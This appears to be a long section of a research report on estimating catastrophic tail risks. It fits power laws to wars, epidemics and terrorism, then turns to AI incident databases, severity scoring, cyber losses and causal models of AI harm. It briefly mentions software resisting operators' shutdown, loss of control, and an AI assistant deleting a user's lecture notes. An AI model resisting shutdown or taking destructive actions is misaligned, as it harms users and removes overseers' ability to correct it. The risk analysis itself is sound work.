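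This comparison depends on what counts as one terrorist attack. Schoenberg (2013) warned that some events could equally be classed as battles or parts of wars, and that it is often hard to say where one event ends and another begins. The Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014 killed roughly 3,000 people. If that was a single attack, the forecast event happened.

### Wars

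The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars break out at random at a constant rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with a tail exponent of 0.53 and a standard error of 0.07. Unlike the 95% interval for terrorism, the one for wars lies entirely below one, so the fitted curve has an infinite mean.

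Other fits give similar exponents but are less conclusive about whether the data follow a power law. *How bad could a war get*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths, with tail exponents from 0.35 to 0.74. Only two of the papers tried other curves, and both found that those fitted too. The essay uses estimates from Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead*, which put the chance that a given war is twice as deadly as the Second World War at 1 in 200, and the chance that it kills 8 billion people at 3 in 10,000. If a new war starts every two years, the chances of at least one such war by 2100 are about 18% and 1.2% respectively.

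No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their estimate. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civilians. The 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths gave a tail exponent of about 0.67 (they report its reciprocal, 1.5). Rescaling each toll to the present world population changed the exponent only slightly, to 0.63.

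The obvious way to respect the limit is to cut the fitted curve off at the world population. Cirillo and Taleb instead stretched the data. If L is the smallest toll they considered and H is the world population, a toll of y becomes

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

With the world population H at 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million, about that of the Second World War, becomes 73.4 million, so the formula hardly changes any recorded toll. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and one that killed 99% would go to 33 billion. A toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Because the transformed toll has no upper limit, a power-law tail is a legitimate model for it. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the transformed tolls, converted it back to real deaths and calculated the mean, which they call the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in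 the record.

For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, in rescaled figures, they put the shadow mean at 36.9 million and the average of the recorded conflicts at 17.7 million. Across their thresholds the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88, and their summary claim is that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean. (The parameters they print give about 30 million when entered into their formula, a ratio of 1.7, so that claim survives.)

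Sample averages usually fall below the true mean when tails are heavy. The shadow mean corrects for this, but it is imprecise. Moving the estimated exponent two standard errors either way, with the scale parameter unchanged, gives values from about 15 million to 54 million, and the bottom of that range is below the sample mean. More than 60% of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data.

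The largest data points are doubtful. The biggest conflict by share of population is China's Three Kingdoms period, which Cirillo and Taleb put at 38 million deaths, or 19% of the world at the time. That toll covers decades of fighting that historians group under one name. Cirillo and Taleb say the usual figure of 13 million deaths for the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion could be ten times too high, because it comes from tax censuses that may have collapsed along with the administration. Rescaling deaths to today's population makes such ancient events larger still. Clauset objects that this implies a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

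### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which covers 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000, but the average is 4.9 million, mainly because of a few events such as the Black Death, with 137.5 million deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the tail exponent is 0.62.

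Only 25 epidemics lie above that threshold, and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that with more data the mean could be finite. They changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, ten thousand times, and the mean came out infinite each time. This test addresses inaccurate tolls but not the main source of error, which is the small number of large epidemics.

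The published shadow mean (the average death toll estimated from a fitted curve) for epidemics above the threshold is 20.1 million, against a recorded average of 13.9 million. This comparison understates the gap. The calculation used a scale parameter that already allows for the two-thirds of epidemics below the threshold, so 20.1 million is an average over all 72 epidemics, whose recorded average is 4.9 million. For epidemics above the threshold, the fitted curve implies a shadow mean of about 57 million, four times the recorded 13.9 million.

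The physicist Álvaro Corral questioned the power law itself. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics and generated 72 artificial ones from it. The artificial data passed the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean, even though a lognormal has a finite mean. One test tracks the largest event's share of the running total, which should shrink toward zero if the mean is finite. With this lognormal, the share shrinks so slowly that 72 events are too few to show the decline. The power law fit about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal.

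Corral's lognormal curve has a finite mean, but that mean is about 25 million deaths, five times the recorded average. Half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more than 13 billion people, which exceeds the world's population. The lognormal therefore needs a population limit almost as much as the power law does.

| Record | Events in the tail | Threshold (deaths) | Tail exponent | Rough 95% interval |
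|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 (Clauset and Woodard) | 994 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 51 | 7,061 in battle | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.67 |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 331 | 25,000 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25 | 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.4 to 1.7 |

### Whether tails thin out near the top

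Some analysts think that these extrapolations greatly exaggerate the risk of human extinction, because under a power law deaths are as likely to double from 4 to 8 billion as from 4 to 8 million. *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, tests this with annual conflict deaths as a share of world population from 1400 to 2000. It fits power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The estimated annual chance of extinction is around 1 in 8,000 when the fit includes nearly half the years, about 1 in 100,000 when it includes only years in which at least 0.1% of humanity died, and about 1 in 110 billion when it includes only the worst 32 years.

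The post attributes the thinning to the fact that deaths cannot exceed the population, but that limit cannot explain it at such low death tolls. Cirillo and Taleb's formula changes a toll of 1% of humanity by only half a percent, so a tail that starts to bend at 0.1% must be bending for some other reason. Splitting wars into years may be part of the reason, because it turns one very large event into several moderate ones. A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction*, an earlier post in the same series, objected that scholars of international relations normally count deaths per war.

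The data for the worst years are also poor. The researcher who compiled the catalogue guessed that it captures 3% to 5% of conflict deaths around 1400, and called this barely better than a wild guess. After the post corrects for the missing deaths, the worst years move from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, the time of the Thirty Years' War. The 32 bad years fall within a few long wars, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent observations. Even if they were independent, the sampling error in the exponent would change the final probability by a factor of more than a million, although the result would still be very small.

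Better reasons to expect a thinner tail come from how wars work. *How bad could a war get* cites Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky, who argued in 2004 that very large wars are rarer than a power law predicts. The proposed explanations are that, as a war draws in more of the population, public pressure to end it grows and it becomes harder to supply and coordinate. The essay finds neither fully convincing, and notes that nineteenth-century armies could hardly have killed everyone however long they fought, whereas nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons may have removed that limit. If so, even an accurate estimate of where the tail thinned in past wars would be a poor guide to the next one.

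### What a record must satisfy

These disputes suggest five conditions that a record of past harms should meet before anyone uses it to estimate harms larger than it contains.

The standard error of the tail exponent α implies that the tail must contain about (1.96 × α × ln m / ln 2)² events to estimate the frequency of an event m times the threshold to within a factor of two either way. For α = 1.2 and an event 10,000 times the threshold, that is about 980 events. Estimating the frequency of an attack the size of 9/11 takes about 500, and the terrorism record has 994. For a war that kills 8 billion people, the estimate requires about 440 wars above Clauset's threshold, given his exponent of 0.53. There were 51 in 181 years, so at that rate 440 would take some 1,500 years.

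The process must also be stationary, which it would not be over that length of time. Stationarity is hard to establish even for shorter periods. Ten large wars, in the top quarter by battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five began between 1940 and 2003. To test whether the change was real, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and assigned them sizes at random from the historical record. In 62% of these simulated histories, a peace occurred that was at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The quiet would have to last about another hundred years to be significant evidence of a change. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point about conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, which came on average 93 years apart, so sixty years without one prove little. The record is too thin to show whether war has become rarer.

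White (2013), in his reply to Clauset and Woodard, gave an example of how forecasts from past data can fail. No US president was assassinated before 1865, so someone forecasting from the record in 1864 would have expected no assassinations in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902, using the previous forty years, would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one. Gill (2013), in another reply, doubted that attacks from 1968 to 2007 came from a single process, because groups such as the Provisional IRA had faded while terrorism spread to places where it had been rare.

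Estimates of the tail exponent are biased if larger events are more likely to be recorded. If the probability of recording an event of size x is proportional to x to the power b, the recorded tail exponent is α − b, where α is the true exponent, because the record misses a larger share of small events than of large ones. For example, if an ancient war a hundred times larger than another was ten times as likely to appear in a chronicle, b is 0.5. A true exponent of 1.2 would then appear to be 0.7, and a finite mean would appear infinite.

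Cirillo and Taleb checked their war data for missing events by deleting conflicts at random, and the estimated mean almost always remained infinite. Random deletion removes small and large events at the same rate, so it cannot expose the bias that arises when records miss small wars more often than large ones. Their high threshold reduces this bias, because historians are less likely to have missed a war with 25,000 deaths than one with 3,000. Gill notes a further gap in terrorism databases, which contain the attacks that happened but few of those that police prevented. The fitted tail therefore describes terrorism under past levels of policing.

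Extrapolation also requires a mechanism that would produce large events in the same way as small ones. Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch proposed one for terrorism in 2007. In their model, a plot's potential death toll grows exponentially with planning time at rate k, while the authorities uncover plots at a constant rate r. A plot survives to time t with probability e^(−rt), by which time its potential toll has grown by a factor of e^(kt). The probability that a toll exceeds x is then proportional to x^(−r/k), a power law with α = r/k. An α of 1.4 means that the detection rate is 1.4 times the growth rate of the potential toll.

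Taleb describes a similar effect in epidemics. The growth rate varies only mildly from one epidemic to another, but deaths increase exponentially with the growth rate, so they vary wildly. If growth rates follow an exponential distribution, deaths after a fixed time follow a power law.

Unlike a curve that merely fits the data, both mechanisms imply where the extrapolation should stop. Extra planning cannot raise the death toll of a knife attack indefinitely, and Mohler asked whether attacks with knives or guns could ever kill 10,000 people, as the fitted power law allows. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect.

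Finally, somebody has to survive to keep the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start from the fact that people cannot find in their own past an event that would have prevented their existence. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption had probability P of happening in some stretch of the past, and humanity had probability Q of surviving it. People who are alive to look back will find the catastrophe in their past with probability

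PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 9%, so the survivors' record understates the hazard by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q falls toward zero. The bias affects hazards that could have ended our species and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. For example, nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, however common such asteroids are, because humans would not have survived the impact.

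The model takes P as known. An analyst who is unsure of P could argue that humanity's survival is evidence about it. The chance of surviving is 55% if P is 0.5 but 99% if P is 0.01, so survival favours the lower figure. The legitimacy of this argument depends on whether people may treat their own existence as something that could have failed to happen, and philosophers disagree about this.

Evidence that does not depend on human survival avoids the problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly instead of counting craters. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the date of the Earth's formation. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The paper derives an upper limit of about one such event per billion years. The limit covers only natural catastrophes from outside the Earth,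 such as a spontaneous collapse of the vacuum of space.

The correction is negligible for most of the harms in this section. After an attack that kills 3,000 people, or an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity, Q and the overconfidence factor are both close to one. The selection effect becomes serious only for events that would leave few or no survivors.

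## Recorded AI incidents

The record of harm from AI is short and comes mostly from news reports. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit reports of harm or alleged harm involving an AI system. Its editors group all reports about one event under a single number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 additions from May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. TechRound reports 346 entries for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes.

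The 148 additions are a poor guide to how often harm occurs. Some describe events from as far back as 2020. At least 15 concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed election fakes there and then searched the local press for older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

Many governments use definitions drafted by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) describes an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly do so. The paper also defines serious incidents, and AI disasters, which disrupt a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope. None of these definitions sets a threshold for deaths or financial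 losses.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically applies the first two definitions to news articles, and an AI model writes the reason for each label. The monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, nearly 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database. The entries for two days that month include an AI assistant that deleted a law professor's lecture notes (the professor got them back), a plan by the airline Qantas to outsource 850 jobs, and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. An analyst who counted these as three similar events would learn little about severity.

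### How an incident gets its score

The main source of severity scores is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The tracker scores each incident separately in 13 categories of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, and gives no overall score. Most of the categories come from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and Negligible also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

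A language model scores the incidents. In the original procedure, described in Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, one of Anthropic's Claude models processed each incident in two requests. It first summarised the press reports and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm from a structured list, without seeing the original reports, because commentary in the articles had led to wrong scores. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from the one a person would give, and a few were further off.

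Human reviewers do not agree much on the severity of AI incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently scored ten incidents in ten categories. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The models are therefore a reasonable substitute for a human scorer, but because the reviewers agreed so little, this does not show that the scores are accurate.

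Errors of this kind matter most at the top of the scale, because estimates of the tail depend on the entries there. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data for 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and 10 scored 5. If the model gave a 5 by mistake to one in 200 of the other incidents, it would add about seven false entries to the top level.

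The scores also depend on what counts as one incident, a problem the terrorism data shared. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examine Grok, a chatbot whose users made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They think a single image might score 2 or 3, while the whole episode would score 4 or 5. An editor could therefore record the episode as thousands of moderate events or as one severe event, depending on whether the images are filed separately or together. The tracker scores individual incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many small events.

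### Whether severity follows a power law

Nobody appears to have published a power-law fit to recorded AI incidents as of December 2026. The closest study looks at errors in models' answers, which may or may not lead to harm. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 openly available models 10,000 factual questions and had other models score each error from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. A stretched exponential fitted 13 models best, a truncated power law four, and an ordinary exponential four.

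Wang points out that a scale with a maximum cannot support claims about what happens far out in the tail. When Wang merged the scale's nine steps into five levels, the ranking of models by the heaviness of their tails barely correlated with the original ranking (0.16). Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the pattern of errors on easy ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models, and only four came within a factor of 1.5. The slope of the distribution was about the same on both sets of questions, but errors of every size were more frequent on the hard ones. Forecasts of AI incidents could fail in the same way if they get the shape of the tail right from past uses but miss a jump in frequency when people give AI harder jobs.

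The MIT scores cannot yield a tail exponent because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring how much worse one level is than the next. For example, suppose the 332 incidents whose financial score was not 1 all scored 2 or higher (a few may have scored 0). Ten of them, or 1 in 33, reached level 5. Under a power law, the share of events at least m times as large as the threshold is m to the power −α, so α equals ln 33 divided by ln m. Here m is the ratio of the smallest loss at level 5 to the smallest at level 2, which cannot be determined from the scores.

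| Assumed increase in loss per level | Level 5 starts at | Implied tail exponent | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times level 2 | 1.7 | finite |
| 3 times | 27 times level 2 | 1.1 | finite |
| 10 times | 1,000 times level 2 | 0.5 | infinite |
| 100 times | 1 million times level 2 | 0.25 | infinite |

The same ten incidents are compatible with every row. Published dollar values for each level would help, but the top level would still have no ceiling. On a related five-level scale that MIT FutureTech wrote for an expert survey, the highest level for financial loss runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so two losses that differ by a factor of 100 could get the same score.

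Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each severity level, without assigning distances between levels, and measure how unequal the counts are using versions of the Gini index, which economists apply to incomes. Environmental harm scores highest on their main index, at 0.461. However, this index rises when incidents are concentrated at any one level, including the lowest, and equals 0.462 when every incident is at the same level. Nearly all the environmental scores are Negligible. The top-ranked categories are therefore those with the least recorded harm. A second measure in the paper, which accounts for the order of the levels, ranks environmental harm last. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not imply greater severity, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention.

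Journalists are more likely to report a large loss than a small one, so press coverage probably makes the tail look heavier than it is, as patchy chronicles do for ancient wars. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody knows how many incidents the press missed.

Estimating the exponent would require losses measured in dollars or deaths, and a reporting threshold above which nearly every event is recorded. Some incidents have dollar figures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that cost its victim $25.6 million. But in Atherton's list, only 7 of the 122 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592 include a sum of money, ranging from about $2,000 to $75 million. The $75 million is the combined proceeds of scam networks linked to one software platform, not a single loss.

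Some reported sums are not losses. In one of the monitor's entries, a man used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid, but the bid was fake and nobody lost that amount. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes the value exposed to a system, the loss that follows, and the incremental loss, which is the loss beyond what would have happened without the system. Incremental loss is the hardest to measure. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to fake a kidnapping might have made the call without AI and succeeded less often. *R-BED* recommends stress scenarios where no defensible loss distribution exists, so that analysts do not invent a figure for the tail.

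Laws could supply the missing threshold. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report serious IT incidents, and one criterion is a financial impact above €100,000, according to Gomez and colleagues. If a similar rule covered AI incidents, estimating the frequency of a €1 billion loss would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000. With an exponent of 0.65, the formula used for older disasters requires about 290 incidents above the threshold. California's legal thresholds for catastrophe would be far too high, because a register that started there might stay empty for years.

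The record would also need a rule for what counts as AI. Incident 3 in the database is the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after an automatic flight-control system pushed the planes' noses down. That system followed simple fixed rules, unlike frontier AI, but a tail fitted to deaths in the whole database would depend heavily on these crashes.

### Incidents per unit of use

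A count of incidents means little without a measure of how much people use AI. Road safety analysts handle the same problem by dividing deaths by miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose authors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, attempts a similar adjustment for frontier AI from 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series, each relative to its starting value: AI Incident Database entries involving generative AI, lawsuits over such systems, and separate disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about content they removed or reported and accounts they banned. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and company spending on access to models, which has double weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 value and the usage index 19 times,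 or roughly 100% and 350% growth a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

Leaving out any one series still gives a decline of between 69% and 89%. Of the 36 versions that leave out two, 35 also show a decline. The exception leaves out both the public incidents and the lawsuits, so only company disclosures remain, and these have hardly any data for 2023.

The authors call their evidence directional. They have only three annual data points, and their incident index mixes realised harm with allegations in court and misuse that a company stopped. Firms that invest more in detection find more violations, which raises the index. Companies also have reasons to hide failures of their internal AI systems, and the press may lose interest in AI errors as they become familiar. Both would lower the index. The authors suspect that underreporting is the larger effect in the public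 database. If underreporting has grown over time, part of the recorded decline is not real.

The study's appendix includes a comparison based on data from a single company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its count of moderation reports and actions grew 5.1 times while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection could explain why the ratio did not fall further, but the comparison suggests that the 80% figure depends a good deal on which data series are used. For example, company spending on models, which has double weight, grew 25-fold over the two years.

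Even if incidents per unit of use really did decline, the risk may not have fallen. The yearly number of incidents nearly quadrupled because use grew faster than reliability improved. If incidents per unit of use fall by 80% while the average loss per incident rises fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use stays the same.

The study reports signs that the largest losses are rising. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline had to honour a discount worth a few hundred dollars. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths that families attribute to chatbots could also settle for millions each. However, these examples don't track the largest loss in each year. The $25.6 million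 scam happened in early 2024, so the largest losses may have changed little between then and 2025.

The largest loss tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if nothing else changes. With a tail exponent of one, 3.8 times as many incidents typically bring a largest loss 3.8 times as large, and with an exponent of 0.65 it is nearly eight times as large. The jump from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions is much bigger than that, so if the examples are representative, something else changed as well. The tail may have become heavier, or companies may be trusting AI with more valuable work, which would multiply small and large losses alike and leave the exponent unchanged. The paper describes its evidence as "signs of thickening tails", but rising maximum losses alone cannot distinguish a heavier tail from a larger scale.

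### Four years without a catastrophe

Frontier AI has been in wide use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no event since then has clearly met the legal definition of a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. T years without a catastrophe therefore rule out rates above about 3/T a year, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

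After four years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next twelve months would be 53%. The record cannot exclude a risk that most people would find intolerable, and it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to 1% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast, a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, corresponds to a constant rate of about 4% a year. If that forecast is right, the chance of getting through the past four years without such an event was 85%. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance was 98%, so the absence of an event favours the lower rate only slightly.

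The count of zero also depends on which events are attributed to AI. Incident 1492 in the AI Incident Database concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Counting this strike as an AI catastrophe would raise the upper limit on the rate from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

The rule of three also assumes a stationary process, which describes AI poorly. Suppose the rate of catastrophe doubles every year, as the incident index roughly did. If the first year's exposure is 1 unit, the first four years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth year brings 16. The limit on the fifth year's rate is then 3 × 16/15, or 3.2 catastrophes a year. We could infer almost nothing about the next year from the past four, because most of the exposure would still lie ahead.

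The main reason to doubt stationarity is that the models keep changing. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish without help doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. The study estimates that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars and 45 for aircraft. Four years of AI incidents therefore cover about six generations of the technology. At its latest pace, the database would add about 400 incidents of all sizes and kinds per generation, and few would include a dollar figure.

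New abilities can also make possible kinds of harm that could not appear in earlier records. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No incident from 2022 to 2025 involved an attacker with such a tool, so those years provide no direct evidence of what an attacker would do with one. The mix of recorded incidents has shifted as well. About half now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

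Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they would be more informative than years without one. Gomez and colleagues describe how security researchers reached an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rate the harm that occurred at 2 or 3 and the harm that criminals could have caused at 4 or 5. The tracker's severity scale covers only harm that occurred.

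### Losses from cyber incidents

Cyber incidents are the closest older analogue to AI incidents, with a longer record and better figures, but analysts disagree about how heavy the tail of losses is. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies by Martin Eling and co-authors that put the tail exponent of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. It also cites an analysis of banks' operational losses, which include losses from fraud and system failures. The exponents in that analysis ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business, and six were below one.

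Studies of data breaches, which make up a large part of the cyber record, disagree about how breach sizes are distributed. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette reported in 2010 that the number of personal records lost per breach has a power-law tail with an exponent of about 0.7. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found in 2016, from a decade of US breaches, that the sizes are lognormal. As with epidemics, the studies disagree partly because one fitted a power law only to the largest events and the other fitted a lognormal to the whole range.

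Two curves can match for ordinary and fairly bad incidents but give very different estimates of catastrophic losses. In this invented example, the power law starts at $1 million, and the lognormal has the same median and one-in-100 loss.

| | Power law, α = 0.65 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| Loss that 1 incident in 100 exceeds | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
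| Incidents that cost more than $1 trillion | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Mean loss, capped at $100 trillion | $1.2 billion | about $80 million |

The choice of curve changes the frequency of trillion-dollar losses by a factor of 300 and the mean by a factor of 14. Both curves have heavy tails, so an analyst who uses cyber data can at least rule out a bell curve or an exponential.

Breach size is also measured in records, and the cost of a breach probably rises more slowly than the number of records. If doubling the records raises the cost by 70%, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.9 for dollars, which is closer to one but still below it.

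Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest also found that data breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade they studied, despite headlines to the contrary. A heavy-tailed distribution could produce the record-breaking cases without any upward trend. For the same reason, the apparent rise in the largest AI losses may not reflect a real trend.

The cyber record is most useful for AI-assisted cyberattacks, where the victims, the assets at risk and the kinds of loss are largely the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) used a public database of cyber incidents to check whether its list of possible losses from AI agents was realistic. Private data or passwords were exposed in 93% of the incidents, and operations were disrupted in 27%. The paper deliberately does not use the same data to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. That seems right, because the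 attackers in those incidents had human limits on speed and skill, and AI is likely to change the frequency of attacks before anything else.

There are a few precedents for failures of critical systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that this cost tens of billions of dollars in the United States. The crash was not caused by an attack, so a tail fitted only to attacks would miss this type of event. The study also estimates that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could likewise cause correlated losses across thousands of customers.

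Some analysts use expert judgement to add the missing part of the tail. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from data on a similar system without AI, such as an ordinary warehouse robot, and assumes that with a small probability ε the failure comes from a second, more extreme distribution. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the second tail, and can correct both with later data. Suppose the data show that an ordinary failure costs $1 million on average, and experts estimate that an extreme one costs $10 billion on average. The expected loss per failure is then about $1.1 million if they set ε at 1 in 100,000, and about $11 million if they set it at 1 in 1,000.

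The cyber record contains no events comparable to biological attacks or loss of control. Data breaches do not kill people or spread by infection, and no past cyber incident involved software that resisted its operators' attempts to shut it down.

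## Causal models of how AI harm could grow

Where no comparable record exists, the case for a heavy tail has to rest on a mechanism by which ordinary causes produce a few enormous losses. Researchers have proposed several. A model that starts from heavy-tailed inputs does not explain why losses would be heavy-tailed, so it helps to check what distribution each one assumes for its inputs.

### Crossing a threshold

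Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when conditions change gradually. In the model, a control parameter fluctuates at random. Perrier suggests it might be the computing power used in training, the system's autonomy, or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, with a loss that depends on how far it jumps.

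Perrier's main claim is that, for large losses, the chance of exceeding a given loss matches the chance of crossing the threshold. In any version of the model, a large loss cannot be more likely than a crossing, because there is no loss without a crossing. Whether it is as likely depends on what happens just past the threshold, and the paper contains two versions with opposite implications.

In one version, the damage is greatest just past the threshold. Suppose the loss is $1 million divided by the distance past it. A loss above $100 million then requires the parameter to land within 0.01 of the threshold, and a loss above $1 billion requires it to land within 0.001, which is ten times less likely. That is a power law with a tail exponent α of one. (Perrier uses α for the control parameter instead.) The parameter itself can follow a bell curve, since any smooth curve is nearly flat over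 so short an interval. This version therefore produces a heavy tail from mild randomness, but the chance of exceeding a loss keeps falling as the loss grows, so it does not match the chance of crossing the threshold. It is also hard to see why an AI system barely past a threshold would do more damage than one far past it.

The other version is Perrier's working example, the fold, in which the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance. A very large loss then requires the parameter to go very far past the threshold, so the losses have the same kind of tail as the parameter. If the parameter follows a bell curve, the losses have a thin tail, and if it has a power-law tail with an exponent of three, so do the losses. Perrier gets a heavy tail here by assuming that the parameter can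 go arbitrarily far past the threshold and that its excesses have a suitably heavy tail. The loss also does not really jump at the threshold, because it is close to zero just past it.

Perrier calls this a toy model and does not fit it to data. The paper cites scaling laws, the finding that an AI model's errors fall as a power of its size and computing power, but these laws describe a smooth relationship between two quantities, not how harm is distributed. Perrier advises monitoring the control parameter and keeping it well below the threshold, which follows from the half of the claim that always holds. However, the paper does not identify the parameter or its threshold for a real system.

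### One flaw, many users

Another mechanism, correlated failure, needs no threshold. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an AI agent that has a 1% chance per year of a failure costing $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies suffer one each year, and the total almost never exceeds $140 million. If all the companies use the same model, and their agents fail only when a shared flaw makes them all fail at once, the total is zero in an average of 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

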